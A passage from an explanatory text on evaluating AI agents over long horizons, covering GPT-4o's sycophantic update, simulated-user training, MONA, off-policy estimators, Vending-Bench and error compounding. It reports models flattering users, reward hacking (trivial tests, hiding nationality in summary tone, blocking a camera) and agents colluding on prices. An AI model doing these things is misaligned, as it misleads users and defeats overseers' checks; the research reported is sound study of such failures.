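OpenAI had a related problem with ChatGPT, which 500 million people used every week. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Researchers call this tendency to please sycophancy. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI had concluded that the model was behaving badly. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

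The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight.

OpenAI had tested the update before release. Its offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it, judging by their ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and released the update because the user results were positive. A model trained to earn thumbs-up ratings is likely to do well in a trial that counts them, so the trial was a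 poor check on that part of the training.

OpenAI has since said that it will treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when user trials look good. Its account is less useful for establishing the cause, because the update combined several changes, including new ways of using memory and fresher data, and OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes the wider evidence linking preference training to sycophancy as mostly observational.

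*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), a report from Meta, shows a similar divergence and gives more of the measurements. It describes 15 successive versions of a model for social chat on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The twelfth version used far more emojis and won more than 70 per cent of comparisons according to a reward model trained on user traffic, but engagement fell in a live test. The team now treats reward-model win rates above 65 per cent as a warning and aims for about 60. The next three versions kept to this limit, and engagement recovered.

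Taking small steps and checking each against live results therefore seems to work, since seven of the eight versions released to the public raised engagement. However, each test lasted only seven days. Engagement over a week is itself an early signal, so a chatbot could pass every test and still be bad for its users over a year.

### Scoring a reply by simulating what follows

One remedy is to judge a reply by where the conversation goes next. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, do this in four steps:

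1. The model drafts a reply to the conversation so far.
2. A second language model plays the user, with a goal that the first model does not know, and the two continue the conversation for a few turns.
3. A scoring rule rates the whole conversation. It adds a score for completing the task to a judge model's score for interactivity, and subtracts a penalty for length.
4. Training favours the replies whose simulated conversations score higher on average.

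If $t_{1:j}$ is the conversation up to and including the reply $m_j$, $t^f$ is a simulated continuation, $g$ is the user's goal and $R^*$ is the score of a whole conversation, the reward for the reply is

$$\mathrm{MR}(m_j) = \mathbb{E}_{t^f}\left[R^*(t_{1:j} \cup t^f \mid g)\right]$$

In one test, a user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. One reply gives code immediately but wrongly assumes that the user wants common words removed. Another asks what the user needs. A judge of immediate helpfulness prefers the first reply because it looks more complete, but the second scores higher in simulated continuations of the conversation because it leads to correct code. Wu and colleagues found that looking two turns ahead gave most of the benefit with a reasonable amount of computation.

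They trained Llama-3.1-8B this way and compared it with the same model prompted to ask questions. Against simulated users, one trained version raised the share of coding problems solved from 11 to 13 per cent and of maths problems from 12.5 to 16.5 per cent. The judge's interactivity score for document writing rose much more, from 62 to 92 out of 100, but interactivity was part of the training reward. In a study, 201 people wrote documents with an assistant. Their satisfaction was 17.6 per cent higher with the trained model than with the original, and they took 10.4 per cent less time.

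The training also made the model ask unnecessary questions. On a separate set of questions, it asked for clarification on 53 per cent of the ambiguous ones, up from 16 per cent, but it answered only 72 per cent of the clear ones directly, down from 90 per cent.

A bigger worry is that the simulated user may not behave like a real one. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one small assistant against different simulators, keeping everything else the same. The usual kind of simulator is a language model told to play a user. The alternative was a model the team fine-tuned on what real people wrote to chatbots.

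Training against the role-playing simulator raised the assistant's score with that simulator from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. When 283 people compared assistants in writing tasks, this one won only 50.6 per cent of its comparisons with the untrained original. The assistant trained against the fine-tuned simulator won 58.1 per cent. Using a larger model to play the user did not significantly help, whereas a larger fine-tuned simulator did.

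Suh and colleagues used a different assistant from CollabLLM's and gave one reward for a whole conversation instead of looking ahead from each reply. Their study was therefore not a replication, and it does not refute the gains Wu and colleagues found with real people. But better scores against a role-played user are weak evidence that an assistant has improved.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 user simulators with 451 people and found that the simulated users gave uniformly more positive feedback than the people did. More capable models did not necessarily simulate users more realistically. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) warns that some simulators agree with an assistant's mistakes, and that an assistant trained with them can learn to exploit this.

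*SimulatorArena* (2025) is more favourable, concluding that simulators can be an effective, low-cost substitute for people in evaluation. Both views can be right, because a simulator that ranks existing assistants well may still have weaknesses that an assistant will learn to exploit in training. Suh and colleagues suggest testing each assistant with simulators that were not used to train it. This is cheaper than a user study and exposed the same failure in their experiments.

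*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) trains simulators to write the user's turns and also rate each of the assistant's. If these ratings are used as the reward, they will need the same check against real people.

### Optimizing one step at a time

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, take almost the opposite approach. Their concern is reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want. They focus on hacks that take several steps, where an early action sets up a later payoff. Myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA) removes the incentive for such plans:

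1. The agent takes an action.
2. An overseer estimates how much the action will help with the rest of the task, without observing its consequences.
3. Training reinforces the action according to this approval and any immediate reward, and ignores all later rewards.

In the notation of the paper, the agent in state $s_i$ learns to choose the action $a$ that maximizes

$$r^I(s_i,a) + r^A(s_i,a)$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the approval. All the foresight comes from $r^A$. In the shop, an overseer who expects high prices to drive customers away would mark down policy B on the first day. One who does not expect it would let B through.

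Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA on three tasks. In one, a language model writes tests for a program and then writes the program. It gets one reward for correct tests, even if they aren't thorough, and another when the program passes them. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which also counts later rewards, taught the model to write tests that were trivial to pass. The model trained with MONA got less measured reward but wrote programs that did better on a separate set of high-quality tests.

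In another task, a model summarises a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decides on the loan from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer perfectly. With ordinary training, the model encoded nationality in the tone of the summary, describing the same finances more negatively for some applicants. With MONA, it scored about as well as is possible without using nationality.

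The last task is a small grid in which an agent should push one box into a hole, but can block a camera and collect the reward twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports, from the original team's released data, that the agent cheated in 91.5 per cent of runs with ordinary training and in none with MONA. This confirms the published difference but is not an independent rerun of the experiment.

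MONA argues against the use of hindsight in RLHS. In the loan task, it tested approval based on outcomes. A frozen model made a decision from each summary, and the result became the summary's score. The agent again learned to hide nationality in the summary. The same objection applies to CollabLLM, which also scores replies by simulated outcomes and has the model itself continue the conversation.

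But MONA does not prevent one-step hacks, such as sycophancy, an example Farquhar and colleagues give. If the approval had come from the same thumbs-up ratings, training GPT-4o one step at a time would still have rewarded flattery. RLHS addresses cases where a single reply can fool the rater, while MONA addresses multi-step plans that no rater would notice. A system can have both problems, and using RLHS can weaken MONA's protection because hindsight brings outcomes back into the reward.

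MONA's main drawback is that the agent learns only strategies whose merit the overseer can foresee. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo, the Go program that beat Lee Sedol. Experts first thought one of its moves was a blunder and later considered it brilliant. An agent trained with MONA would probably not have learned that move. In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of the time because they thought better monitoring was enough. They proposed it for much more capable systems.

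A practical overseer will also make mistakes. In the camera task, the original team added noise to the approval and still found settings that worked, but with noisier approval the agent had to look more steps ahead, which makes cheating more likely. Heath replaced the perfect overseer with simple models trained to recognise intended behaviour and cheating. In the best run, the agent never cheated, but it behaved as intended only 11.9 per cent of the time, compared with 99.9 per cent under perfect approval. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and it had little opportunity to cheat because it rarely completed the task.

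## Estimating a new policy from old records or in simulation

An evaluator who has complete records of one policy's trajectories may be able to estimate the value of another policy without running it, a method called off-policy evaluation. For example, if the shop's old rule sometimes set very high prices late in the month, its records contain evidence about the high prices that policy D charges from day 11. A ten-day trial of D cannot supply that evidence.

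But the old rule charged those prices less often than D would, so the plain average of its returns is not D's value. The evaluator has to correct for this difference, which gets harder as the horizon grows.

### Weighting old trajectories

Let $h_t$ be the history at step $t$, which contains all earlier observations and actions and the current observation. The probability of a whole trajectory under a policy $\pi$ is a product:

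$$p_{\pi}(\tau) = \mu(o_1)\prod_{t=1}^{H} \pi(a_t \mid h_t)\,P(o_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t)$$

Here $\mu$ gives the probability of the first observation and $P$ the probability of what follows each action. Customers react to a price and not to the rule that set it, so $\mu$ and $P$ are the same for the old policy $\pi_b$ and the new policy $\pi_e$. They cancel when the evaluator divides one probability by the other:

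$$w(\tau) = \frac{p_{\pi_e}(\tau)}{p_{\pi_b}(\tau)} = \prod_{t=1}^{H}\rho_t$$

Here $\rho_t$ is the new policy's probability of taking the recorded action at step $t$, given the history, divided by the old policy's probability of taking it. The product $w(\tau)$ is the trajectory's importance weight. Multiplying each recorded return by its weight and averaging the results gives an estimate of the new policy's value that is correct on average. For this to hold, the old policy must have had some chance of taking every action the new one might take after the same history. The evaluator needs only the two policies' action probabilities, not a model of the customers.

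Suppose the old rule chooses between a high and a low price by a fair coin toss each morning, and the new rule picks the high price with probability 0.6. The ratio is $0.6/0.5 = 1.2$ on a high-price day and $0.4/0.5 = 0.8$ on a low-price day. The two are equally likely under the old rule, so the average ratio is 1 and the mean squared ratio is $(1.44+0.64)/2 = 1.04$. Over $H$ days the mean squared weight is $1.04^H$. As a rule of thumb, $n$ weighted trajectories give about as precise an estimate as $n/1.04^H$ runs of the new policy.

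| Steps | Mean squared weight | What 10,000 old trajectories are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 6,800 |
| 50 | 7.1 | 1,400 |
| 100 | 50.5 | 200 |
| 200 | 2,551 | 4 |

Over 200 days, the new rule typically charges the high price about 120 times, but only about 3 in 1,000 old runs have at least that many high-price days. An old run with an even split gets a weight of 0.017. Even though the two rules are quite similar, almost all the old runs get very little weight, and a handful determine the estimate.

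Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of trajectories. This introduces some bias but keeps the estimate within the range of the observed returns. Over a long horizon, one trajectory can still carry nearly all the weight.

### Regression, doubly robust estimates and marginal weights

Regression avoids weights. In fitted-Q evaluation, the evaluator learns a function $Q(s,a)$, the expected total reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the new policy afterwards. Each old step supplies a training target:

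$$r_t + \gamma \sum_{a'} \pi_e(a' \mid s_{t+1})\,Q(s_{t+1},a')$$

On day 30 the target is that day's takings. On day 29 it is that day's takings plus the predicted takings for day 30 at the prices the new rule would set, and so on back to day 1. This works if the state contains everything that affects later rewards, the records cover the situations the new policy reaches, and the fitted function is flexible enough. If $Q$ is wrong for the last days, the error enters the targets for all earlier days, and more records would not remove it.

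The doubly robust estimator for full trajectories combines regression with weighting. Let $V(s)$ be the average of $Q$ over the new policy's actions, and $w_{1:t}$ the product of the first $t$ ratios. Then

$$\hat V = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[V(s_1) + \sum_{t=1}^{H}\gamma^{t-1}\,w_{1:t}\,\bigl(r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - Q(s_t,a_t)\bigr)\right]$$

with all quantities inside the square brackets taken from trajectory $i$. The last bracket is the gap between what happened at a step and what $Q$ predicted. As with Nam and colleagues' version, which relies on soft surrogacy, the estimate is correct on average if either $Q$ or the ratios are right. But their version needs a weight only for the opening of a run. Here the correction at the last step carries the product of all $H$ ratios, so the estimator is stable only when the gaps are small.

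Marginal importance sampling, which Qiang Liu and three colleagues set out in *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (2018), weights visits instead of whole runs. Li, Bi and Ding (2026), in *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents*, define the weight as

$$w(s,a) = \frac{d^{\pi_e}(s,a)}{d^{\pi_b}(s,a)}$$

where $d^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the share of its time, with later steps discounted, that a policy spends taking action $a$ in state $s$. If prices in the coin-toss example have no lasting effect on the shop, the weight is 1.2 or 0.8 on every day. The mean squared weight then stays at 1.04 for any horizon. If prices do have lasting effects, the weights must also reflect how often each rule leaves the shop with few regular customers, but they need not multiply from day to day.

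This method requires the old policy to visit every combination of state and action that the new one visits. It also relies on the Markov assumption that what happens next depends only on the current state and action, not on the earlier history.

The Markov assumption is awkward for language models, because an agent's next action can depend on anything in its interaction history. The obvious remedy is to treat the whole text as the state. But a run can reach a particular history only through the exact actions and observations that it contains, so the environment's probabilities cancel again:

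$$\frac{d^{\pi_e}(h_t,a_t)}{d^{\pi_b}(h_t,a_t)} = \prod_{k=1}^{t}\rho_k$$

The weight is again a product of ratios. The only remaining benefit is that the weight on the reward at step $t$ excludes later ratios, which an older method, per-decision importance sampling, already achieves. The evaluator also cannot pool records, because two long runs almost never share a history.

A shorter state, such as the date and a shop's stock and cash, makes pooling possible but may leave out something important. Two shops can match on all three while only one has a delivery on the way.

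### How far apart language-model agents are

*Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) measured these ratios on four benchmarks. When the new agent took a random action half the time, the logarithm of the trajectory weight reached ±24 nats on HotpotQA (answering questions by searching), ±18 on ScienceWorld (science tasks in a text game), ±35 on ALFWorld (household tasks in text) and ±28 on WebShop (buying products from a simulated website). A nat is a unit of natural logarithm, so 35 nats is a factor of about $1.6 \times 10^{15}$. In the coin-toss example, one day contributes about 0.2 nats.

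The HotpotQA runs were short, with at most 12 steps, so 24 nats means an average factor of at least 7 per step. The doubly robust estimator produced values as large as $6 \times 10^{20}$ on HotpotQA, where the score cannot exceed 1.

The data also failed the basic condition for importance weighting, because the old agents always produced the most likely next token and so, strictly speaking, had no chance of taking any other action. Liu and colleagues used the model's token probabilities in place of the agents' true action probabilities. Records from an agent that sampled its actions would be a fairer test of weighting, although ratios of this size would still make it fail over a long horizon.

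### A learned simulator

Liu and colleagues propose ADWM, which learns from old records to simulate the environment. It uses a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it in stages.

1. An encoder turns each recorded observation into a list of 64 numbers. The diffusion model learns to generate the next list from the history and the latest action.
2. To test a new agent, the simulator starts from a recorded first observation. An adapter turns its list of numbers into eight input vectors that the agent's language model can process in place of text.
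3. The agent chooses an action, and the diffusion model generates the next observation in 50 stages. Guidance steers it towards observations after which the agent would find its own later actions likely.
4. The two alternate until the simulator predicts that the task has ended or the run reaches 30 steps. ADWM averages the scores of 32 or 64 such runs.

The guidance is questionable because it favours observations that suit the agent, which may make the simulated world easier than the real one. In a real environment, what follows an action does not depend on which policy took it, which is why the environment's terms cancel in the importance weight. The paper argues that, with a perfect model of the old records, full-strength guidance reproduces the new policy's trajectories exactly, but the proof leaves out the old policy's probabilities. If the old policy picks an action 90 per cent of the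 time and the new one picks it half the time, the formula gives 90 per cent instead of 50.

Guidance may still offset other errors in practice. Removing it lowered the rank correlation between the estimated and true order of the policies on WebShop from 0.90 to 0.30. A rank correlation of 1 means the two orders match, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

The main tests use five versions of each new agent, which act randomly 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 per cent of the time. The last column below shows how well an evaluator would do with no data, assuming only that more random actions make an agent worse. That column is derived from the true scores that Liu and colleagues publish.

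| Agent tested | ADWM | Weighted importance sampling | Fitted-Q evaluation | Assuming random is worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.90 | 0.90 | −0.10 | 0.90 |
| ScienceWorld | 0.82 | 0.97 | −0.21 | 0.97 |
| ALFWorld, first version | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.82 | 0.97 |
| ALFWorld, third version | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| WebShop | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.90 |

ADWM beats the standard estimators on average, and Liu and colleagues attribute the high scores of weighted importance sampling to numerical accidents. Fitted-Q evaluation was at a disadvantage because the agents do not give a probability for every possible action, so the paper's version assumed that the agent always takes the action with the highest $Q$, which is a different policy. But ADWM never did better than the rule that needs no data. On a harder sixth test, which pools ten versions of two HotpotQA agents, ADWM scored 0.81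 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.23 to 1.00), while neither of the two estimators in the table exceeded 0.13.

ADWM's estimated values are far too high. The third ALFWorld agent succeeded in 25 per cent of real runs without random actions and in none when every action was random, but ADWM estimated 79.2 and 77.8 per cent. The correlation for this agent also ranged from −0.50 to 1.00 depending on the random seed. The published correlation was calculated after averaging the estimates over five seeds.

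On WebShop, attempts to match the adapter's output to the correct web page did no better than chance, so it is hard to argue that the agent was reacting to simulated pages there.

ADWM generates each observation as a whole rather than one token at a time, so a wrong word early in an observation cannot spoil the rest of it. Errors still spread from one step to the next. If the simulator leaves the right product out of the search results, the agent browses the wrong products, and every later observation follows from that. Liu and colleagues give no bound on the total error, and the old runs averaged only 6 to 30 steps.

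An evaluator also cannot judge the simulator by how well it predicts held-out records, because that accuracy had no consistent relation to the accuracy of its value estimates. Liu and colleagues suggest ranking candidates with ADWM, then doing a small number of real runs with the best ones or those hardest to tell apart.

### Choosing new runs to fill the gaps

Li and colleagues also combine old records with a few real runs, but they choose those runs by what the records lack. Their method, CAD, calls the new runs probes and works in rounds:

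1. Estimate from all the data so far how the environment responds to actions and which states and actions the new policy would visit.
2. Find the pattern of visits that best fills the gaps in the records, allowing only patterns that some policy could produce from the usual starting point.
3. Run that policy for part of the budget and add the results to the data.
4. After the last round, estimate the new policy's value with marginal weights.

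The size of the gaps is

$$\Psi(q) = \sum_{s,a}\frac{d^{\pi_e}(s,a)^2}{q(s,a)}$$

where $q$ is the share of the combined data at each state and action. This is the mean squared marginal weight, so it plays the same part as $1.04^H$ did for whole trajectories. Suppose the new policy divides its time equally between two situations, but 99 per cent of the old data come from one of them. Then $\Psi$ is 25.3. If the evaluator adds enough runs of the new policy to make up a tenth of the data, $\Psi$ falls to 4.5. If those runs all go to the neglected situation, it falls to 2.6. A probe can therefore be more useful than a run of the very policy under test.

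In a maze with 15 squares and 20 steps, the new policy's value was 3.02. With 100 old runs and no probes, marginal weighting had a mean squared error of 8.8, almost as bad as guessing zero. Five runs of the new policy reduced the error to 0.74, and five CAD probes reduced it to 0.085. With 50 probes, the two approaches had nearly equal errors. Per-decision importance sampling had an error of 1,661 with 200 old runs, even over only 20 steps.

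CAD also did better in a rocket-landing game of up to 1,000 steps. With 1,000 old runs and 200 probes, its mean squared error was 23.8, compared with 55.5 for running the new policy. Results were closer in a driving simulator based on recorded Waymo traffic, where running the new policy was slightly more accurate than CAD with 500 old runs and 100 probes. The driving test is also weak evidence about long horizons, because it discounts rewards by 10 per cent every tenth of a second, so the first two seconds carry about 88 per cent of the weight.

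None of these experiments involves a language-model agent. CAD needs the new policy's action probabilities and a manageable number of states. In the landing game, Li and colleagues kept the number of states manageable by grouping situations into 160 cells. Grouped text histories, like any other short state, might leave out information that matters. The main comparisons also omit the simplest alternative, ignoring the old records and averaging the returns of the new policy's own runs. With 200 runs available, that average might be good enough.

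### Running the whole horizon in a hand-built simulation

Programmers can also write the rules of a simulated environment and let the agent run in it to the end. This requires no importance weights or old records, and it reveals changes that occur late in a run. It directly estimates the policy's value in the simulation, but how closely the simulation resembles the real world remains uncertain.

*Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) tests models in a simulated vending-machine business. The agent orders stock, sets prices and pays a daily fee, and a run takes more than 20 million tokens. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that went badly wrong. A model would misread a delivery schedule, forget an order or get stuck in a loop of irrelevant messages, from which it rarely recovered. The failures had no clear relation to when the context window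 filled up.

The current version, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, simulates a year. The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day for the machine's location. It finds suppliers on the internet, negotiates by email and moves deliveries from storage to the machine. Sales depend on price, weather, season and the day of the week. Suppliers may overcharge, deliver late or go out of business, and customers may demand refunds. The score is the bank balance at the end of the year, but the run stops early if the agent fails to pay the daily fee for more than ten days in a row. A full run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages and 60 to 100 million output tokens.

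| Model (leaderboard of September 2026) | Average balance over five runs |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 ± 1,074 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 ± 2,094 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 ± 1,181 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 ± 1,338 |
| Grok 4.6 | $9,047 ± 1,604 |

According to Andon Labs, the best models keep using their tools at a steady rate throughout the year and get good prices from suppliers. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page cites an estimate by Andon Labs that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, four times the top score.

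Five runs are too few to rank models with similar results. The $245 difference between the two Claude models is well within the margins, whether these are standard errors or the spread of single runs. GPT-6 Astra's lead of $4,333 is 1.8 standard errors of the difference in the first case and 4.1 in the second. As with policy C, a few runs can also miss a rare disaster. An agent that ruins the business in one year out of ten would get through all five runs without a failure 59 per cent of the time.

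The bank balance also leaves out how the agent earned the money. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that in a version with competing machines, three models emailed one another and began to coordinate prices. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. The score does not include the legal risk of fixing prices, which a real company would care about.

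Real customers can also behave in ways the programmers did not anticipate, just as real users differ from the simulated ones in chatbot training. Anthropic's *Project Vend* had a model run a small real business to see how the simulated results carry over. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) says that none of its agents running real businesses had made a meaningful profit, even though staff regularly intervened. One customer persuaded an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4 to sell credit for future purchases at a discount, in effect borrowing on terrible terms. The customer had also asked the agent to include trust and business scores in every message, and the agent seemed to put those scores ahead of profit. The older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, however, had usually made money in the first simulation.

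The latest real-money test, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, was much shorter than a year. Three models each started five online businesses of their own design. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each business had $1,000 in capital and ran for 77 hours from 30 November 2026. All 15 lost money, and together they made 12 sales. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, with an average loss of $89 per business and no sales. Claude Fable 5.2's businesses made 11 of the 12 sales but lost an average of $203. Measuring profit after three days favours businesses that spend little, because advertising counts as a loss immediately, while the customers it attracts may not buy until later.

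## How errors and confidence add up over many steps

Few evaluators can afford many long runs, such as a simulated year of *Vending-Bench 2*, but checking single steps is much cheaper. An evaluator who knows how often an agent gets a step right can calculate its expected success rate on a task of any length, provided the steps depend on one another in the way the calculation assumes.

### From one step to many

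Consider a task that succeeds only if all of its $H$ steps are right. Let $r_t$ be the per-step reliability at step $t$, the probability of getting that step right given that the earlier ones were right. The probability of success is the product of these numbers:

$$P(\text{success}) = r_1 \times r_2 \times \dots \times r_H$$

If every step has the same reliability $r$, this becomes $r^H$. An agent that gets 99 per cent of steps right completes a 100-step task 37 per cent of the time. At 99.9 per cent, it succeeds 90 per cent of the time.

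| Per-step reliability | Success at 10 steps | At 100 steps | At 1,000 steps | Steps at which success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 60% | 0.6% | almost 0% | 14 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 |
| 0.999 | 99% | 90% | 37% | 693 |

The last column comes from solving $r^H = s$ for the number of steps, with $s = 0.5$:

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln r}$$

When $r$ is close to 1, this is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the length of task that an agent can complete half the time. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the formula to argue that short tests can hide progress. Raising step accuracy from 99 to 99.5 per cent looks trivial on a single-step test, but it increases the length of task that an agent can complete half the time from 69 steps to 138.

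The same sensitivity makes forecasts of task success from single-step checks unreliable. Suppose an evaluator checks 300 steps and finds three errors. The best estimate of $r$ is 0.99, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.971 to 0.998. For a 100-step task, that interval corresponds to a success rate between 5 and 81 per cent.

### How the curve bends

The forecast $r^H$ also assumes that reliability stays constant, that errors are independent and that the agent never recovers from an error. Real agents can violate all of these assumptions, making the actual success rate higher or lower than the forecast, depending on the violation.

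If an agent's per-step reliability falls during a run, a forecast based on its early steps will be too high. An agent with a per-step reliability of 0.99 for 50 steps and 0.97 for the next 50 completes the task 13 per cent of the time, but a forecast that assumes 0.99 throughout gives 37 per cent.

Errors that cluster in certain runs have the opposite effect. Suppose half of an agent's tasks are easy, with a per-step reliability of 0.999, and half are hard, with a reliability of 0.9. Overall success is 67 per cent at 10 steps and 45 per cent at 100. An evaluator who fitted a single $r$ to the 10-step result would get 0.961 and predict only 2 per cent success at 100 steps. The hard tasks fail early, so easy tasks make up a growing share of the runs that have not yet failed.

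Recovering from errors also raises the success rate. If an agent with a 1 per cent error rate notices and repairs nine errors out of ten, only one step in a thousand does lasting damage, and its success rate at 100 steps is 90 per cent. Checking each action separately would miss the recovery, because the error and its repair are different steps.

### Models that see their own mistakes

Sinha and colleagues tested how errors add up using a task that needs almost no skill. The model receives a dictionary that pairs five-letter words with numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn it gets one word, looks up the number and adds it to a running total. Since the model is given the knowledge in the dictionary and the plan as a sequence of words, it can fail only in carrying out the plan.

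The team tested Qwen3 and Gemma3 models of 4 to 32 billion parameters, which had to answer without reasoning first. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. Even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of remaining error-free through turn 15. With a constant 99% accuracy per turn, the chance would not have fallen below 50% until turn 69. Larger models lasted considerably longer than smaller ones, although their first-turn scores were almost the same.

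The accuracy of individual turns also fell as the runs went on. This could be because the prompt grew longer or because it contained the model's earlier errors. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With a fully correct history, the smaller models did worse than at the start, but models with more than 200 billion parameters remained almost perfect. As the share of wrong answers rose, accuracy fell for all of these models, even the largest. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning. They suggest it happens because language models learn to continue text plausibly, and more errors are a plausible continuation of a history full of errors.

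Self-conditioning, in which a model imitates its own earlier errors, matters when a task can still succeed after a few mistakes, because it makes recovery harder. A shop can recover from one badly chosen price, but a model that treats that price as a precedent may set several more. Self-conditioning cannot lower the chance of a perfect run, because a perfect run contains no errors to imitate. For the same reason, an evaluator who tests single steps only after correct histories will not detect it.

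Qwen3 models that reason before answering did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer in the prompt was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained these models to complete the task rather than produce a likely continuation, or that removing old reasoning from the prompt may have let them handle each turn independently. For models that do not reason first, removing the history helped, but asking them to check their own answers did not fully solve the problem.

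Reasoning also let models do far more in one turn. Without it, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not reliably add more than six numbers. The researchers searched for the longest list that each reasoning model could add with at least 80 per cent accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176 numbers, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432, Grok 4 managed 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120. Under the constant-reliability formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to 99.99 per cent accuracy per step and Claude Sonnet 4's to 99.95 per cent, so a difference of 0.04 percentage points would account for a fivefold difference in length.

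These are 2025 models, and adding numbers is much simpler than running a business. Each step has only one correct action, and a model could in principle add different parts of the list separately. The paper's appendices also report self-conditioning on household tasks, web shopping and general assistance, so the effect is less likely to be specific to addition.

### A test of the power law on agents

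Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, fitted decay curves directly. The study covers nine models, 10,664 trajectories and tasks of 2 to 32 steps. Its four families of artificial tasks all have answers that a program can check:

- *Ledger* asks for an account balance after a series of operations.
- *Refchain* asks for the final value of a variable after a series of assignments, with distractions in between.
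- *Cipher* asks for a short string after a series of edits.
- *ToolQA* asks the agent to follow a hidden chain, using a tool call at each link to find the next one.

For each of the 36 combinations of model and task family, Mittal compared the fit of a geometric curve ($r^H$), a straight line, and a threshold, where success stays high and then collapses. The geometric curve fitted best in 28 of them. Among the first three families, success fell fastest on cipher and slowest on refchain, so the rate of decay depended heavily on the kind of task.

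The most dramatic results come from ToolQA, the only family in which the agent chooses its own tool calls.

| Model | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 100% | 87% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 100% | 67% | 27% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 93% | 67% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 100% | 20% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 7% | 13% | 33% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 73% | 7% | 13% |
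| Claude-3-Haiku | 100% | 47% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 20% | 53% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The table supports a weaker claim than Mittal's, which is that every model falls from near-perfect success to near zero. Seven models start at the ceiling, but one never succeeds, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite does better at four steps than at two, and Qwen2.5-7B rises from 7 per cent at four steps to 33 per cent at 16. Every figure is a multiple of one fifteenth, which suggests about 15 runs per cell. With so few runs, an observed success rate of 13 per cent is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 4 to 38 per cent.

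Still, the decline of the larger models is too big to be noise and steeper than a constant reliability per step would produce. Qwen2.5-72B's 87 per cent at eight steps implies a reliability of about 0.98 per step, which would give 75 per cent at 16 steps. The observed figure was 13 per cent, a drop that an evaluation ending at eight steps would have missed. If the first half of a 16-step run was as reliable as an eight-step run, reliability in the second half must have dropped to about 0.79 per step.

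Mittal also reports that errors become more likely as a run proceeds, citing a drop in average step accuracy on long tasks from 0.58 in the first third of a run to 0.44 in the last third. But the paper says that agents rarely recovered from an error, so later steps include more runs that had already gone wrong. Average accuracy would then fall even if the risk of a first error stayed constant.

#### Natural, compressed and padded prompts

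Mittal gave models the same ledger, refchain and cipher problems in three forms to test whether the number of steps or the length of the prompt was responsible. The slopes below show how the log-odds of success changed each time the number of steps doubled.

| Form | What the model receives | Slope per doubling | Odds of success multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | One instruction per turn, with the full history | −0.44 | 0.64 |
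| Compressed | One instruction per turn, with a carried-over state and only recent history | −0.69 | 0.50 |
| Padded | All instructions in a single turn | −0.40 | 0.67 |

The natural form had the highest success rate at every length. Success declined significantly faster with the compressed form, while the padded form started lower than the natural one but declined at nearly the same rate. Mittal concludes that the number of steps drives the decline, not the length of the prompt.

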